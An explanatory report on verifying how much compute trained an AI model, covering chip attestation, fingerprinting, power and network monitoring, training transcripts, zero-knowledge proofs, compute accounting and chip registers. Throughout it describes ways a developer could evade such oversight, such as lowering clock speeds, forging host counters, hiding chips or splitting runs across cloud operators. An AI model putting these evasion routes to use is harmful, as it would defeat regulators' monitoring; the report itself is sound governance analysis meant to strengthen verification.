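A model's training compute may also include work done outside the main cluster. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the Commission counts the cumulative compute that contributed to its abilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model or an earlier version of the same one), unless the data are publicly accessible.

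Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best 1 trillion for training. The Commission counts the generation of all 10 trillion:

2 × 100 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a fifth of the EU limit. The work could have taken place months earlier, in a different building and on a different type of chip. Even perfect identity records for the main cluster wouldn't include those chips.

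Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem. The model attempts many tasks, and training then makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers can generate the attempts on one group of chips and update the parameters on another. The Commission's general rule would presumably count the compute for both steps, since both contribute to the model's abilities. It excludes the compute for training a reward model, a separate model that scores the attempts, even if that training ran on the same chips.

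Whether an hour of chip time counts can depend on what the developer later does with the results. Generating synthetic data counts if the developer keeps the data private but not if it publishes it. If the developer generates many samples and selects the best, the rejected samples count too, but a failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer discards the results. The chips might have the same identity records, hours and utilization in all these cases, so a verifier would need to know what each job was for to tell them apart.

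## Where does the comparison with memory modules fail?

A memory module stores data and returns it on request, and its SPD record sits in a separate chip that only holds that record. An accelerator runs its own software, some of which helps produce the report that a verifier reads. The accelerator's owner can also change settings that affect how fast it computes, and may have a reason to mislead the verifier.

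### Firmware that reports on itself

An SPD EEPROM returns the same bytes whatever condition the memory is in. A buyer who relies on those bytes has to trust only whoever last wrote them and the machine that reads them.

A signed report from an H100 depends on the firmware of several small processors inside the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, one of them, the GPU System Processor, takes over much of GPU management from the driver and responds to the SPDM messages that set up an encrypted connection.

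The report is therefore only as reliable as the code that assembles it. Gu and colleagues point out that firmware that passes Secure Boot can still have vulnerabilities, and that Nvidia may have since revoked it. Attestation partly solves this by including version numbers, so a verifier can reject a version with a known flaw. It can't help with an unreported flaw, because the flawed firmware has the hash that Nvidia expects.

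### One type, many speeds

The peak performance of a chip depends on how many of its processing units work and how fast its clock runs. The fastest version of the H100 has 132 units called streaming multiprocessors. Each can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, and the rated peak assumes 1.83 billion cycles per second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second

The number of units varies between products. The GH100 design has 144, but Nvidia disables some of them in every H100, and the PCIe version has 114. A record that names the exact product would account for this difference.

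The clock is harder to record because it can change from minute to minute. An administrator can lower the clock or cap the GPU's power, and an overheating GPU slows down automatically. As long as the owner can't raise the clock above the rated speed, the rated peak remains a valid upper bound on training compute, but the estimate below that bound becomes less certain. If the developer in the example had run its 10,000 H100s at 70 percent of the rated clock, the 30-day run at 40 percent utilization would have used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 1.03 × 10^25, below the EU limit. A developer could say that it had lowered the clock to save electricity, and a record written at the factory would contain no evidence either way.

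Operators can also divide a chip among customers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU, which can split an H100 into up to seven parts. A verifier that mistook the parts for whole chips could overcount them sevenfold. According to the paper, virtualization also hides low-level measurements, which makes it hard to attribute computation to a particular user. The host computer can also detach a GPU from one virtual machine and assign it to another, so two customers could truthfully report the same serial number for different weeks of the same month.

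### A repair that failed the check

A legitimate repair can make a genuine chip fail attestation. An H100 reads most of its data from high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package and connects to the GPU through many separate channels. When a channel develops a fault on certain Hopper GPUs, Nvidia's diagnostic procedure can permanently disable the channel by setting fuses in the chip. According to an Nvidia advisory, the GPU still works normally afterward, and the customer avoids an unnecessary return.

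The repair changes the hardware measurements that attestation checks. Drivers before version r550.127.05 didn't recognize the change as legitimate, so repaired GPUs could fail attestation with an error about mismatched measurements. The advisory lists five affected versions, including 550.113, although the range in its title ends at r550.90.12. Nvidia recommends upgrading the driver and says customers that have already had a failure should refer their security teams to the advisory.

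Nvidia states that failures caused by the repair are not a security vulnerability. But according to the advisory, a failure on a Hopper GPU only "might" have this cause, and the error message doesn't show whether the repair caused the failure on a particular chip.

Suppose that 200 of the developer's 10,000 H100s had been repaired this way and that someone had tampered with 5 others. With an old driver, the verifier could see 205 failures, only about 1 in 40 of them caused by tampering. It would make 200 false accusations if it treated every failure as cheating, but it couldn't ignore the failures without missing the 5. It would do better to have the drivers upgraded and test again, which should clear the repaired GPUs and leave 5 to inspect. This works only because Nvidia knew about the repair and changed its software to allow for it. Before the new driver came out, the verifier would have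 had to examine the chips or accept someone's explanation.

A signed factory record would have passed throughout, and would also have passed on a chip with altered firmware, because neither the repair nor the firmware change alters the record. Live measurements can detect both kinds of change, but somebody must keep the list of permitted changes current for as long as the chips are in use.

### Who gains from a wrong answer

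A computer's owner wants its SPD record to be right because the machine depends on it. A wrong entry in a report to a regulator doesn't slow down a training run, and a developer that understates a model's training compute could avoid the duties that come with systemic risk.

The verifier's information also passes through a host computer that the developer or its cloud operator controls. A signature protects an attestation report in transit, but the usage figures are unsigned. Monfared and colleagues write that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log to check them against.

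Some researchers therefore measure the GPU from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) assumes the verifier doesn't trust the operator's declaration of what a GPU is running. Its experiment used a probe clamped to the GPU's power supply, so the readings didn't depend on the host's software.

### The false GPUs at io.net

Owners sometimes gain by overstating their hardware. The company io.net rents out GPUs belonging to many independent suppliers, and in 2024 it planned to reward those suppliers with its own cryptocurrency. That April, people registered large numbers of GPUs that didn't exist.

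The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid. He said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect to the network in one "enormous spike" and that the people responsible were after the rewards. The company spent several days identifying and blocking the fake GPUs, then said that the network was fully operational, although the supply of GPUs might be lower for a while as partners rejoined. It kept to its launch plans and announced a second rewards program for May. Critics had already questioned io.net's published numbers.

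The io.net network had recently reported more than half a million machines, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. After running tests, io.net counted 120,000 as verified, but it later found that this number was also inflated and that only around 12,000 GPUs were real, active and suitable for use in clusters. Some of the other 108,000 may have been real GPUs that were offline or unsuitable, so it is unclear how many fakes passed the tests. Still, a regulator who relied on the "verified" count would have overestimated the usable hardware tenfold.

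The io.net help page *Proof of Work* describes an hourly test of each device. The device has to solve a numerical puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve but very little to check. The system also confirms that the device has as much memory as its owner claims, which helps distinguish devices that solve puzzles at similar speeds. Because the time to a solution depends partly on luck, a correctly configured device can occasionally fail, and io.net advises its owner to repeat the setup.

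This test would take a lot of computing time from a cluster that is training a model. It can load a device for up to 15 minutes an hour, which comes to as much as 60,000 chip-hours a day for 10,000 chips. According to the page, suppliers also should not use the device for other jobs while it is on offer.

### Testing speed

For an accelerator, the nearest equivalent to a memory test is to set a calculation and time the answer.

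Monfared and colleagues tested several such calculations on Nvidia GPUs. One was multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers), which accounts for most of the arithmetic in large language models. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, it picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C is wrong and r is suitably chosen, the check catches the error at least half the time. They used five rounds, so a wrong answer would pass no more than 1 time in 32.

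The time a chip takes to solve a puzzle is harder to interpret than its answer. In another experiment, a small GPU solved puzzles while also running a language model. The puzzles took longer than usual, and a larger model caused a longer delay. A slow answer can therefore mean that the chip is slow, busy or running at a reduced clock speed.

A fast answer shows that the hardware is at least that fast. That is enough for a customer who suspects that a supposed H100 is really an A100. It is little help to a regulator who suspects that a declared A100 is really an H100, since a faster chip can also answer slowly. Memory tests likewise can show that a module has at least the stated capacity, but not that it has no more.

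A chip's internal layout gives a different kind of evidence. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured how long each processing unit on a rented GPU took to read from different parts of memory. On the V100, an older Nvidia chip, the pattern showed a single memory system. On an H200, the units formed two groups of 66, and reads across the divide took about 31 clock cycles longer. A B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, had two groups of 74 and a delay of 30 cycles. These differences are large compared with the typical variation of 0.09 cycles measured in a six-hour run on another GPU at full load.

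A customer can run this test without special access or Nvidia's cooperation. But the comparison included only one GPU of each of these types. The method also identifies a layout rather than a product, so it might not distinguish an H100 from an H200, which has the same chip design. Alpay and Alpay consider the manufacturer's attestation stronger where it is available, and they acknowledge that a provider can refuse to run the test.

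### Clues in a model's output

The output of an AI model can also contain clues to the type of chip that ran it. Computers round the results of their calculations, and different chips add numbers in different orders, which can change the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example that rounds to whole numbers after each step. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 first gives 101, and adding 0.5 then gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding 100.4 then gives 101. Real chips round much more finely, but a language model performs billions of operations, and the differences can accumulate.

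Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on the probabilities that a language model assigned to possible next words. The researchers knew which model it was and could run it themselves on each kind of hardware. In their hardest test, the classifier had to identify the GPU (an A100, A6000 or L40S), the number format and part of the software at once. It was right 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for random guessing. Accuracy was 100 percent for one 16-bit number format but 64 to 74 percent for the other.

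In tests with image-recognition models, the method couldn't distinguish two GPUs with very similar designs. The results also change with the batch size (the number of requests a server processes together), so a verifier would need separate reference data for each common batch size. For language models that the classifier had not seen in training, Zhang and colleagues tested only whether it could identify the number format, not the chip.

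Many services show users only text, without the probabilities. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) identified chips from text alone. They asked three small language models thousands of questions, including yes-or-no questions where a tiny numerical difference could change the answer. When the temperature, which controls the models' randomness, was zero, their classifier correctly identified an H100, A100 or L4 every time. At higher temperatures, its average accuracy was between 58 and 78 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. When the classifier had learned from text generated at a different nonzero temperature than the one in use, accuracy fell to between 34 and 42 percent.

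This method also requires reference systems with the same hardware and software as the target. Wimbauer and colleagues warn that it may not work at all on proprietary systems such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the developers a regulator would want to check use proprietary systems.

A given numerical test can't tell some chip types apart. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) lists the same numerical fingerprint for the A40, a data-center GPU, and the RTX 3090 Ti, a gaming card. Both fingerprints change with newer software, but they still match each other. A verifier would therefore have to update its reference fingerprints whenever the software changes them, much as Nvidia has to update its expected measurements.

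A more basic problem in a dispute about training is that these tests identify the chip running the model now. A developer can train a model on H100s and then run it on something else. The starting values that DePue recovered from published models are better evidence in this respect because they date from the beginning of training.

### What an active chip makes possible

Because an accelerator can compute, it can also keep a private key and use it to answer challenges, which an SPD EEPROM can't do. Nvidia describes its attestation result as cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic firmware. Speed tests and numerical fingerprints provide only statistical evidence of a chip's type, and they don't show whether its firmware is authentic. Io.net has its own puzzles, but its *Confidential Compute Attestation Overview* now describes Nvidia's attestation for GPUs that support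 it.

A verifier may also be able to recognize an individual active chip without a stored key, which someone with physical access might be able to extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) had a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip because of small manufacturing differences. The verifier also sends a random starting number that changes the race, so the owner can't replay an old result.

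Tee and Happel tried this on 24 H200s, with each run taking about 2.9 seconds. They matched a single run to the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and using the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent. Someone would have to record each chip's behavior before its sale, so the method would be hard to apply to chips already in use. Tee and Happel also haven't established that the fingerprints stay stable over years or at different temperatures, and their sample was small. Even at 98.8 percent accuracy, single-run checks of 10,000 chips would misidentify about 120, and accuracy would probably be lower because each chip would have far more others to be confused with.

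An accelerator can also count what it does. Nvidia's GPUs already count memory errors, and a chip could in principle count its operations too. If the manufacturer included that total in the signed report, the host would find it much harder to alter, but the verifier would have to trust the firmware that does the counting.

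## How could chip records be tied to one training run?

A signed count of operations would show how much work a chip had done, but not what the work was for. To use chip records as evidence about one training run, a verifier has to connect each chip to the job it ran. The verifier also has to know whether the developer's list includes every chip the developer had. Researchers have published several designs that could help with one or both problems, but nobody has built a complete system.

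### What the operator already knows

In a large cluster, a program called a job scheduler assigns work to machines and logs when each job started and ended and which machines it used. An operator that also keeps an inventory of chip serial numbers can combine it with the log to list every chip that worked on a job. That list is enough for the company's own purposes, but an outsider has to trust the operator, because its administrators can edit both the log and the inventory.

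Billing records are somewhat better evidence when the operator and the customer are separate companies. The customer has a reason to dispute hours it didn't use, and the operator has a reason to charge for every hour it provided. But an invoice usually doesn't show what the customer used those hours for.

Operators also collect data on network traffic and power, which can help distinguish training from other work. Ansari reports that software using such measurements has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. The users whose work was measured weren't trying to disguise it, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who are.

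In April 2026 Ansari also wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Two papers have since provided some figures. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in a facility's power use when its chips go through training steps together. In simulations where the operator hid nothing, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, using a meter that took two readings a second. When they simulated eight ways of hiding the training, the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs within a day, even against the most effective one. Power readings from real data centers may be noisier than the simulated ones.

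*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the experiment with a probe clamped to a GPU's power supply, used 23.4 hours of real measurements. The monitor learned the pattern of permitted work and flagged at least 99.9 percent of the periods that contained prohibited training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips with a separate probe on each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine readings somehow. The method also needs a genuine recording of the permitted work to learn from. If the recording is bad, the monitor can miss training and give no warning.

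Both methods detect that training is under way, not which model the chips are training.

### A trace of the model in the chip's memory

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed connecting chips to a particular model through the model's parameters. During training, each chip holds part of the model in memory, and the parameters change at every step. Their values depend on the training data, the settings and all the earlier steps, so a copy from any moment is distinctive to that run.

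The scheme has four steps:

1. At random times, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the parameters in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the firmware records a hash of it.
2. The developer keeps a "training transcript," which consists of the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model from successive points in the run.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random, reads their hashes, and asks the developer for the matching copies and transcripts.
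4. The verifier repeats a few short segments of the training to check that the transcript really leads to those parameters.

An authentic transcript would show the verifier how much compute the training run used and much else, including the data. To protect trade secrets, the developer would hand over only hashes at first. The repeat calculations would run on a "trusted cluster," a set of computers that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world.

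Chip identity matters most at the inspection. The inspector first checks that the serial number in the chip matches the one on the developer's list, which shows that this is the right chip and that the developer hasn't secretly resold it. The inspector then reads the log and looks for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited physical access can undermine remote attestation, so Shavit doesn't rely on it alone. Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage an inspector could find.

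The verifier would need to inspect surprisingly few chips. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and the verifier wants a 90 percent chance of catching a run that reaches twice that on a cluster of 10,000 H100s. (A snapshot from before the run passes the limit proves nothing, so only the second half counts.) Even if the developer spread that second half over a whole year, it would need at least 317 chips at full speed, or 3.2 percent of the cluster. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 percent of those 317 will have saved one in any given month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is therefore:

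0.032 × 0.95 ≈ 0.03

The chance that 75 such chips all lack evidence is 0.97^75, or about 10 percent. So about 75 inspections a year, roughly six a month, would be enough.

Covering the whole world would take far more. Shavit assumed a global stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that catching a run of about this size would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Epoch AI has since counted 20.2 million frontier chips, about twice as many as Shavit assumed, and the number of inspections rises roughly in proportion.

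Shavit describes the scheme as a high-level design with unsolved problems. The largest is checking the transcript. Existing methods rely on rules of thumb, and researchers have shown that false transcripts can pass some of them. Firmware also has no straightforward way to tell AI training from other work, such as climate modeling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips the developer agreed to have monitored. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

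### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, to avoid depending on any single method. Each layer could in principle check a state's entire declaration. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one with network taps and the other with sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

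The layer inside the chips is the closest to a signed identity record. It would produce a workload certificate, a signed statement that particular code and data produced a particular model. When loading a job, the developer declares whether the job is training and where in memory the parameters and data will be. System software protected by Secure Boot then checks this declaration, and the chip signs the result.

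Baker and colleagues suggest that the processor in charge of a cluster could also track the identities of the cluster's chips and include them in the certificate. An unauthorized addition or omission might then be apparent. This proposal links chips to a job more directly than the others do, and device certificates like those on the H100 could supply the identities.

A developer could still present certificates for some jobs and withhold others. To prevent this, a chip could keep a protected count of the certificates it has issued. Alternatively, each certificate could include the chip-hours its job used, and the verifier could check that they add up to the total available.

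A limited version of workload certificates already exists as open-source software. The full version depends on two much less certain things: a reliable way to confirm that the declared parameters and data are the real ones, which still has to be found, and chips that can withstand attacks by a state that owns them. Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of chips could withstand such attacks. Replacing insecure chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

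The layers that depend on people need no new hardware. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. An employee who knows that a run used 15,000 chips instead of 10,000 can report it without any chip records. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are to the developer. Baker and colleagues also expect such reporting to become less effective as AI takes over more of the engineering.

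### Watching the cluster from outside

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. It is separate from the accelerators, so a verifier can use one without trusting the company that made them. But according to Baker and colleagues, a tap on the links between individual chips would have to handle around a terabyte per second, and installing it would mean modifying some of the most advanced and proprietary parts of the hardware. A tap between servers would handle about a tenth as much data, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the verifier would keep only random samples. They describe as "an unsolved problem" how to work out from those samples whether the cluster ran only the declared code.

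*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes a simpler arrangement that could be added to existing data centers. It would place taps only on the links that connect a group of servers to the outside. Each tap sends the verifier hashes of the traffic, while the developer keeps the traffic itself. Later the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside its own data center, where three separate sets of machines repeat the declared work. The developer trusts one set, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. A result can leave the sealed group only if it matches across all three sets.

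Cankaya wants a system that uses off-the-shelf parts, takes weeks or months to install, and costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors. The system would depend very little on signed chip identities. The verifier would identify the machines that handled a job by checking which tap recorded the traffic, and would rely mainly on guards, cameras and inspections to confirm what hardware was connected to each tap.

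This arrangement suits inference (running a finished model) better than training, because most of the important traffic during training stays inside the cluster. Either the monitored area would have to enclose the entire training cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much heavier internal traffic. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and leaves some basic questions open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them. The arrangement also uses a gateway that records a cluster's external traffic, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents that gateway only as a schematic design.

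Cankaya also doubts that total training compute is the right thing to verify, because it provides little information about whether a state is following rules on, for example, which models it may deploy or for what purposes. That objection is fair for a broad treaty but weaker for the EU's AI Act, which bases its main threshold on total training compute.

### A second processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator would pass through this processor, so it could record the work and sign statements about it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key. The owner or a regulator could also have the circuit disable the accelerator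 permanently.

The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records to certify that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that nobody had ever trained a model above some threshold on a particular set of devices. The verifier would identify each device by the key in its enclosure, so it would have much less need for the accelerator's own key. But the total would not include accelerators outside the set, so the verifier would still need a complete list of accelerators.

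Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible," but they expect early versions to compromise on security and to support only simpler rules. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic went through a second processor. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, and data centers could then add it to chips they already have.

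### Cryptographic proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs could confirm how a developer trained a model without revealing the model, but so far they have required far too much computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 paper by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes reducing the computation by proving only a random sample of training steps. It cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the overhead of existing methods is about 500,000 times the computation used for training.

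Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its data, the starting parameters and the model's design. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step, and a separate device hashes the traffic between servers. The auditor then chooses a step, and the developer repeats it on its own chips and produces a proof that the hashed design, data and parameters lead to the hashed results and traffic. Since the developer doesn't know which steps the auditor will choose, it has to be able to prove any of them. The proofs could also show that the run still meets a condition, such as keeping total compute below a legal threshold.

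Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On a budget of $100 million, that is $2 million to $10 million. Most of it would pay for making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable, because chips normally add numbers in an order that varies slightly from run to run. The estimate leaves out the cost of generating the proofs.

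The scheme uses device identity at two points. First, a challenge and response ties the committed model to a physical cluster. Then, hashes of network traffic come from either the auditor's own tap or a network card that proves its identity and firmware, much as Nvidia's BlueField-3 can. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the card weaker than the tap against a well-resourced opponent but easier to introduce. Neither device can observe traffic between accelerators in the same server.

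They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, but they list 13 open problems and haven't yet measured the performance they are aiming for. The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models in one data center, not mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which together account for much of the work at the frontier. They still think it would arrive sooner than custom verification chips, which they expect to take six to ten years. That estimate is much longer than the two-year estimate for guarantee processors, partly because it includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters.

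### Accounting for a month of computing

A developer could prove that it trained one model as declared and still have trained others. Compute accounting addresses this by looking for capacity that the declared jobs don't explain.

Suppose a verifier has confirmed that 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. It assumes that jobs on this cluster achieve at most 50 percent utilization. The most the cluster could have done is:

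10,000 × 2,592,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer declares its jobs, and the verifier checks them by rerunning randomly chosen parts. The checked jobs add up to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained. Some of that is probably idle time and failed machines. The verifier doesn't need to know how much, because the whole remainder is too small to contain a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

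If the inventory left out 6,000 H100s, those chips could have performed another 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP over the same 30 days. The unexplained capacity would rise to about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a hidden run above the EU limit. The conclusion would then be wrong even if every identity record, log and certificate for the original 10,000 chips were accurate, so a complete inventory matters as much as accurate records.

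The result also depends on the assumed ceiling on utilization. If the cluster could average 78 percent utilization, the unexplained capacity would reach 10^25 FLOP even with no missing chips. That is well above the 50 percent the Commission uses in its examples, but Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. A verifier would have to justify its ceiling for the kind of work at issue.

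A remainder of 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP is harmless in a single month, but four such months would add up to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier would have to keep a running total, and might need evidence that the chips were idle for some of that time.

This example uses the simplest of three approaches that Baker and colleagues describe, which is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently. On that assumption, the checked jobs account for about 5.6 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours. Electricity meters on the supply to each server could confirm that total without relying on the chips.

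Another approach is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. This is difficult because the energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the clock speed and the temperature, and because recomputation uses power without adding to the declared total. The remaining approach compares the pattern of power use or network traffic with the pattern that each declared job should produce. It could complement the first approach, because a developer who found a way to exceed the assumed ceiling might produce an unfamiliar pattern.

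All three leave some uncertainty. Baker and colleagues think measurements from outside the chip are most useful when a relatively small amount of undeclared computing would not be a serious problem. In the example, the verifier can accept an unexplained 22 percent because the limit is so high. With the same remainder, the verifier could not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### Finding the chips that aren't on the list

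Identity records can't reveal chips that nobody listed, so the published proposals track chips from the factory onward. Shavit points out that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips. Monitors could count the chips at each plant and follow them to their final owners, whose names would go into a shared directory. If a shipment went missing, its last known holder would be responsible. Random inspections would later check whether the directory was still correct.

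*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at training a single model across several sites, so each site can be smaller. Satellites reliably find data centers that use roughly 10 megawatts or more, but the 6,000 missing H100s would need only about 6 megawatts if they used power at the same rate as the example cluster.

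The missing chips could also be inside a data center that the verifier already knows about. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare a data center with its plans during construction to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

Chips already sold are harder to account for because nobody tracked them from the factory. Owners could declare them now, and inspectors could check a sample, but the verifier would need manufacturers' production and sales records to compare the declarations with an original count. If those records listed signed identities, the verifier could match each chip found in an inspection or a resale to an entry, and the unmatched entries would give some idea of how many chips were still missing.

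### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates most of these mechanisms. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | What it could add to identity records | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage data | Chip-hours and types, on the operator's word | Deployable now |
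| Physical inspection | A check of the chips at a known site | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Whether the chips were training a model | Deployable now if users cooperate; otherwise near-term |
| Power monitoring | A rough measure of activity | Deployable now; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Chip registry | A list to compare with the developer's | Near-term |
| Remote attestation | Proof that listed chips are genuine | Near-term with commercial hardware; requires R&D for use against states |
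| Proof of training | A link from chips to a model | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Signed records of each chip's work | Requires R&D |
| Operation counting on the chip | A total for each chip | Requires R&D |

The ratings date from April 2026, before the zero-knowledge proposal and the two power studies, but none of those is a finished system. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for on-chip counting but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use.

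*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasizes that, until then, access to data centers can make up for some of the missing technology. A regulator with the right to enter a data center could choose 75 chips at random, compare their serial numbers with the inventory, and ask for the scheduler's log of what each chip had run. It could then check those logs against invoices and electricity bills, and question the staff about any differences. A rival state would have to negotiate for the same access.

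## Who would keep and check the records, and what do laws and products now ask for?

An inspector who reads a serial number off a chip needs a list to compare it with, preferably one that the developer didn't write. Few such lists exist. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), neither exporters nor officials at the US Commerce Department had a reliable way to learn who held an AI chip after it was exported.

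### A register of chips and owners

One proposal would create an international nonprofit to keep such a list, named OHGOOD (the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database). It would cover chips that could feasibly do a significant part of the training of a high-risk model. Four kinds of event would lead to an entry:

| Event | Who would report it | What a verifier could learn |
|---|---|---|
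| Manufacture | The manufacturer | That the chip exists, and its type |
| Sale | The buyer, and ideally the seller too | Who owns the chip |
| Rental | The cloud operator, on the renter's account | Who could use the chip, and between which dates |
| Destruction, loss or theft | Presumably the owner | That the chip shouldn't turn up anywhere else |

Reports of sales and rentals would be due within about seven days. The buyer would have to confirm each sale, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips it still had. In principle the buyer could prove receipt by having each chip sign a challenge, but that would require installing every chip, which a reseller with crates in a warehouse can't reasonably do. Companies would also have to name their true owners when they opened an account, so that nobody could hide behind a shell company.

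The register would no longer list chips that go to low-risk owners, such as gamers, but an order number would remain in case the chip later appeared in a developer's data center.

The rental and ownership entries would set an upper limit on how many chips the developer with 10,000 H100s had, and for how long. If the register showed another 5,000 in the developer's name, the omission would be obvious. The register still wouldn't show which of the 15,000 were used for the run.

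A register is only useful if people keep it up to date, and one suggested incentive is a refundable deposit. The manufacturer would pay, for example, 5 percent of a chip's price, or $2,000 on a $40,000 chip, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back in five yearly installments. The owner of 10,000 registered chips would receive $4 million a year, and could lose some of that if a random check found errors. Unclaimed deposits would point to chips that had gone missing. Five percent probably wouldn't deter a smuggler who can resell a chip for far more than it cost, but it might be enough to get an honest company to keep its records current.

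### What the identifier would have to be like

Under the proposal, a chip's identifier should be hard to forge and hard to remove. Removing it should disable the chip or at least leave visible damage. Software should also be able to read the identifier, so that a verifier can check chips remotely and often between in-person visits.

A secure element, a small protected circuit that holds a key, could meet the second requirement. A standalone secure element costs less than a dollar, while an AI chip retails for more than $40,000. Adding one to each of 10,000 chips would therefore add less than $10,000 in parts to a purchase of more than $400 million.

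The one-dollar price is for a separate part, which someone could swap for another. To prevent that, the proposal needs the element to be on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip, so the price is a poor guide to the cost of that design. Nvidia has already paid much of that cost for its recent data-center GPUs, because it fuses a key into each chip during manufacturing.

The proposal would not wait for better identifiers. Most manufacturers already issue serial numbers, and a register could start with those.

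### Cloud operators as record keepers

A register would depend on cloud operators for its rental entries. Erben and colleagues describe a larger role for operators, who could identify every customer with access to more than a set amount of compute and record each customer's corporate structure, true owners and intended use of the compute. Operators could also tell a regulator what kind of work each customer was running and how much of it.

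Billing data that shows the number and type of accelerators and how long they were used would provide much of this information. If a customer had tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network for long enough, it was probably training a large model.

A developer could make its training run harder to spot by splitting the work among cloud operators. Suppose it rented 10,000 H100s, a third from each of three operators. At 40 percent utilization, each operator would see about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, roughly a third of the EU limit. A regulator could add up the three figures only if it knew that the three customers were the same company, so identifying the developer matters as much here as identifying the chips.

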